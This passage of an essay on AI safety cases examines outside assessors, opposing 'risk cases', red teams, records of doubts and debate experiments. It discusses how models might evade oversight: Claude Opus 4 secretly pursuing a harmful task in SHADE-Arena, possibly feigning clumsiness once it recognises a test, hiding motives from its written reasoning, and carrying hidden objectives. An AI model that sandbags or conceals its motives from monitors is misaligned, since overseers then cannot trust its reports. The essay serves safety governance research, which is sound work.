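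The embedded assessors at OpenAI have narrower tasks. Apollo is to test four claims about subversion, METR is to look for misbehaviour in one training run, and Transluce is to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI says these assessments complement its own safety cases. Apollo similarly proposes that, in general, outsiders should try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims.

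Outsiders can write parts of a safety case now, but probably not a whole one. They are best placed to write the parts where the developer's judgement is hardest to trust and there is little enough evidence for a small team to review, such as whether a set of alignment tests would catch a harmful model. Few developers would voluntarily grant everything outsiders would need to write the rest, which is complete records of training and internal use, time to follow the system as it changed, and a guarantee that the developer could not end their work halfway through.

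The developer would need to take responsibility for even a complete and accurate case written by an outsider, because only the developer can act on it. The outsider should answer for the accuracy of its findings, and the developer for the safety of the system. If the two disagree, the developer could still reject the outsider's finding, but it should have to include the finding in its safety case and explain why it is proceeding. British offshore operators already have to record their verifier's reservations about the list of critical equipment.

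## Having an adversarial team write the opposing case

An outsider's unwelcome finding can easily get lost in a long document written to support the opposite conclusion. One remedy is to keep the developer's safety case and have another team write an opposing case, arguing as strongly as the evidence allows that the system is not safe enough. A decision-maker then compares the two. The developer still contributes its knowledge and answers for the system, but the other team has an incentive to find the system's faults.

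### Risk cases and red teams

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) briefly proposes that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, in effect putting an AI system on trial. This would help with the confirmation bias that worries Leveson, because a second group would be assigned to argue that the system is unsafe.

Feakins and colleagues point out that the International AI Safety Report has since cited the recommendation, although the original paper gave few details. They also say that risk cases have a poor record. The UK Ministry of Defence reviewed the method and rejected it. The method's inventors had also meant it to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

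Part of this disagreement is about a name. The "Risk Case" that Haddon-Cave proposed after the Nimrod crash was a safety case with a more cautious title, and the organisation responsible for the aircraft would still have produced it. If the Ministry rejected something similar, its decision is weak evidence about whether a separate team should write an opposing case. Greenblatt's proposed risk report differs from both, because one author would present the arguments on both sides.

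The AI Security Institute has described a simpler arrangement. In a diagram by Buhl and colleagues, a writer sends the safety case to a red team, a group that tries to find flaws in it. The red team either returns it with comments or approves it and sends it to a decision-maker, who can also return it. The developer could use a third party as the red team.

In this sequence the decision-maker receives a case that has survived attack but doesn't necessarily see the objections. A persistent writer can exploit this. Suppose the red team catches a certain flaw 80% of the time, and after each rejection the writer rewords the argument without fixing it. If each reading is independent, the chance that the flaw gets through within four attempts is

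1 − 0.8^4 = 0.59.

A red team would do better if it remembered its earlier objections, but an opposing case gives more protection because the decision-maker reads it even if the writer and the red team have reached an agreement.

### Keeping a record of doubts

Two rival documents can also talk past each other. Safety engineers have developed methods that attach each doubt to the exact claim it threatens. In eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, an author gains confidence in a claim by listing reasons to doubt it and eliminating them one at a time. The method distinguishes three kinds of doubt. Take the invented chatbot that failed in all 40 of its attempts to break into simulated networks:

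- A rebutting doubt is a reason to think the claim itself is false. For example, somebody may have seen the model break into a real network.
- An undermining doubt is a reason to distrust the evidence. The simulation may have crashed in half of the attempts.
- An undercutting doubt is a reason to think that sound evidence doesn't establish the claim. All 40 failures may be real, but the simulated networks may have been harder to attack than most real ones.

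Authors can express their confidence as the number of listed doubts they have eliminated, such as five out of seven. But an author can easily raise this to 15 out of 17 by adding ten trivial doubts and answering them all, which makes the system no safer. An opposing team would have no reason to add doubts that are easy to answer.

Under the stricter test in Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby set out in 2020, the author has to show that no remaining doubt could change the decision if it turned out to be justified. Answered doubts stay in the record with their answers, so that later reviewers can check whether the answers still hold. If the author can't resolve a doubt, somebody has to judge openly whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

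METR did something similar in May 2026, when it published both versions of its review of Anthropic's section on automated research, with an appendix on the differences between them.

### One claim, argued from both sides

The dispute over Anthropic's 2025 pilot report shows what such a record might look like. The claim, the evidence, the first objection and the replies below come from Anthropic (2025), and the second objection comes from METR, though neither used this layout.

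- Claim: on complex tasks, Claude Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning, even when told to.
- Evidence: in a test called SHADE-Arena, the model had to complete an ordinary task and secretly carry out a harmful one as well. When it wrote out its thoughts first, it could not avoid mentioning the harmful task, so it was easy to catch.
- First objection: the model may have recognised the test and pretended to be clumsy.
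- Reply: it would have had to work this out without writing down its reasoning, and then show almost no sign of a deceptive motive anywhere else.
- Second objection: a model may not need to write anything down to act on a simple bad motive, especially if its training discouraged it from revealing such motives.
- Reply: complicated sabotage would still require written planning. Training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, but Anthropic had moved away from this in newer models.
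- Remaining doubt: Opus 4 might act on a simple bad motive without revealing it in its written reasoning.

After reading Anthropic's replies, METR still had the second objection. It considered the remaining doubt unlikely to matter, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. Both reasons get weaker as models improve, so whoever writes the next safety case would need to reopen the question.

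The first objection became more serious before Anthropic published the report. Late in the external review, two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, showed signs of recognising tests more often, and Anthropic said the report did not straightforwardly apply to them.

METR also suggested that the claim define "complex" tasks more precisely, by stating how long a task would have to be before the model could no longer do it secretly. An opposing team could test a claim about hour-long tasks, but if the claim is vaguer, whoever wrote it can always reply that the team chose the wrong task.

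METR's questions also exposed a misunderstanding among Anthropic's staff about how training might affect the model's written reasoning. Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with the reviewers supported changes to training that were intended to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines come closest to requiring an opposing case. Before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues, the training team has to argue that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are adequate. The guidelines include a dissenting report that challenges this argument, and they give senior leaders vetoes.

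According to Bu Shuqing, the guidelines also say that if a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI should immediately start its plan for pausing all the affected runs. Auditors should have enough access to check the argument, and internal oversight bodies should be able to read it. OpenAI promises to publish the results of its investigations into serious misalignment. It could also publish the dissenting reports, with sensitive details removed, so outsiders could see whether they contain serious objections.

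*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies. The policies usually did not make clear who had the final say or a veto, and seven of the companies scored zero for internal audit.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the pilot internally. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman says that this team had the same information as the people who wrote the report, checked their facts and reanalysed many of the results. In his words, it ended up "basically writing a critique". The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. It also drafted a review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic shared the draft with METR (2026).

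The internal reviewers had excellent access, but they worked for the company whose models they were assessing. Anthropic also revised the pilot in coordination with both groups of reviewers, which probably improved it but made the reviewers partly responsible for the result. An opposing team that helps revise a case shouldn't be the only one to judge the revisions.

In August 2026, Anthropic gave the job of reviewing to one of its own models. An instance of Claude Mythos 5 searched internal Slack channels, documents and code for anything that the misalignment section of the draft risk report had misrepresented, left out or redacted too heavily. According to Constantin, it finished in 24 minutes. It declared that it had a conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and called the section candid and largely faithful. But it also made three criticisms:

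- Part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some of the tests had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted the whole of an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less detailed version.

Anthropic called these criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth discussing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the report without doing so. The model's review also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating, whereas an ordinary safety case would give only the final rating.

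Mythos 5 has no salary to lose and can read far more than a human reviewer, but Anthropic trained it, and the section it reviewed was about whether Anthropic's models have dangerous hidden tendencies. If Mythos 5 had such tendencies, its praise would be worthless. Its criticisms are more useful because staff can check them against the company's records whether or not the model has those tendencies.

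Anthropic assigned none of its reviewers to argue that its models were too dangerous. The closest thing to an opposing case on the August report came from a commentator, Mowshowitz, who went through its main claims and rejected several, including the claim that ruling out eight particular routes to disaster comes close to ruling out disaster. He was inclined to call the risk "medium", while Anthropic had called it "low". He also complained that Anthropic several times conceded a version of his objections in the report without changing its conclusions. Anthropic did not have to answer him, whereas OpenAI's training teams have to answer their dissenter.

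### Assigned and sincere dissent

Dissent can become a ritual in which somebody writes the required objections, everybody knows that this person had to object, and the project goes ahead. Experiments on group decisions suggest that this danger is real, although even assigned dissent is better than none. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Schwenk found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's advice than when they had only the advice.

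Groups that agree tend to ask for information that supports their preference. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three, and each group had to choose between two options and could ask for more information first. In some groups all three members had initially preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed. The researchers also told some groups to use a devil's advocate.

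Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of three versions of a devil's advocate. In a related experiment, Nemeth and other colleagues found signs that a devil's advocate led people to think of further reasons for their original view. These groups met briefly and had no technical records to study, so the results may not carry over to engineers who spend weeks on an opposing case.

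Simple arithmetic shows one reason why people might discount assigned dissent. Suppose 20% of systems are unsafe. A team that may decide for itself objects to 90% of the unsafe systems and 20% of the safe ones. If it objects, the chance that the system is unsafe rises to

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16) ≈ 53%.

If the team doesn't object, the chance falls to 3%. But if the team has to object every time, the decision-maker can learn only from its arguments, not from the fact that it objected.

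OpenAI partly avoids this problem in its guidelines by asking the dissenter for an independent risk assessment as well as objections. A dissenter can write the strongest possible criticism and then say they think the risk is low. A company could also look for employees who already doubt that a model is safe and ask them to write the opposing case.

### Access to the evidence

The developer has more people than the opposing team and controls the records. The opposing team's task is easier in one respect, because it needs to find only one serious flaw, while the developer has to defend every important claim. But the team has to know which claims to examine. Suppose a safety case depends on 50 important claims, one of which is false, and the team has time to examine ten. If it picks them at random, it has only a one in five chance of examining the false one.

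Legal scholars have compared trials in which each side gathers its own evidence with inquiries by a single neutral investigator. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had students play lawyers who could buy facts about a case before presenting it. Lawyers with an opponent searched harder than a neutral investigator when the early facts went against their client. The judge then saw more evidence for the weaker side, but the case also looked closer than it was. An opposing team could similarly find dangers that a neutral reviewer would miss, but it could also make a safe system look worse than it is.

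An opposing team needs some information to start with. Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) ran mock disputes in which one party knew a damaging fact. Adversarial questioning uncovered the truth more often than a judge-led inquiry when the other party had a clue to that fact, but less often when it had none. An opposing team that relies on what the developer chooses to send it could be in the same position as the party with no clue.

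*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four teams tried to discover a hidden objective that a model had been trained to pursue. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model from outside, failed. Four teams are too few to measure how much access matters, and they differed in skill. But the result also suggests that an opposing team with access only to the finished model's outputs would often miss what it is looking for.

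If the developer refuses to give the opposing team a relevant record, the decision-maker can treat the related claim as unproven, just as it would if a test result were missing. This lets the developer keep its secrets without relying on claims that nobody else has checked.

### Opponents on the developer's payroll

An employee who writes an opposing case may be arguing against a colleague's project and threatening a manager's bonus. After OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, its dissenters are likely to be more cautious. Even without feeling any pressure, an internal dissenter may also share the company's assumptions. If everybody on the staff believes that a monitor works, nobody will think to list its failure as a doubt.

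Companies can reduce the pressure on dissenters by having them report to a committee of the board that also decides their pay and any dismissal. They can also rotate the work, so that an engineer who attacks a colleague's safety case this month has to defend one next month. Rotation makes criticism a normal part of the job, but it could also encourage people to go easy on each other.

These measures do little to correct shared assumptions, so at least part of the opposing team should come from outside. Outsiders can find weaknesses in systems that insiders know well. Mowshowitz notes that a METR staff member attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Pairing an outsider with an employee would give the team both different assumptions and knowledge of where the records are.

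Someone also has to commission an outside team. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its investors that helps choose its board, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August report. If a rule required an outside opposing case whenever, for instance, a company raised its own risk rating, the case would not depend on someone choosing to request it.

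### When the decision-maker can't tell who is right

Two opposing expert documents may leave a decision-maker more confused than one. AI researchers have tested this concern in experiments on debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two debaters argue for different answers, and a less informed judge chooses between them.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate using difficult questions about long stories. The human debaters had read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations from the text. Other judges instead questioned a single "consultant" who had to argue for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a consultant. The researchers also compared human debaters with less skilled AI debaters. Greater skill made debates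 more accurate but made consultants more misleading. If this holds for safety cases, an opposing team becomes more valuable as developers get better at arguing, including with the help of their own models.

These figures imply a substantial improvement in the earlier example, where 200 of every 1,000 systems are unsafe. If the judge is equally accurate about safe and unsafe systems, then at 74% accuracy it accepts 592 safe systems and 52 unsafe ones, so about 8% of the accepted systems are unsafe. At 84%, it accepts 672 safe systems and 32 unsafe ones, and the unsafe share falls to about 4.5%.

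Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found similar benefits with AI debaters. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% without help to 88%, and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. But Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of argument did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks and found that they were consistently more accurate with debate than with a single consultant. Debate also made judges more accurate than answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see, but the results of that comparison were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics.

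Safety cases are harder to judge than questions about a story, because a debater can quote the line that settles such a question, but no document contains a line that settles whether a model has hidden motives. After experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can make a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and that an honest opponent may be sure the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the mistake. The judge then has to weigh a detailed argument against a vague objection.

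Because the developer bears the burden of proof, a judge who can't tell whether its argument has survived an objection should not accept the case. This protects the public against an argument too complicated to check, but it also gives opponents an incentive to create confusion. A team that wanted to stop every release could raise more obscure doubts than any developer could answer. The decision-maker should therefore require the team to state which claim each objection attacks, how it could change the decision, and what evidence would answer it.

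The two teams can sometimes settle a dispute by agreeing on a test in advance. In the argument over Opus 4, Anthropic could have trained a copy of the model to have a simple harmful motive, under the same pressure on its written reasoning, and let METR check whether the usual monitoring detected the motive. If the monitoring had detected it in only 5 of 20 trials, Anthropic would have had to withdraw or narrow its claim. If the monitoring had detected it in all 20, METR would have had less doubt, but still some, because researchers had planted the motive.
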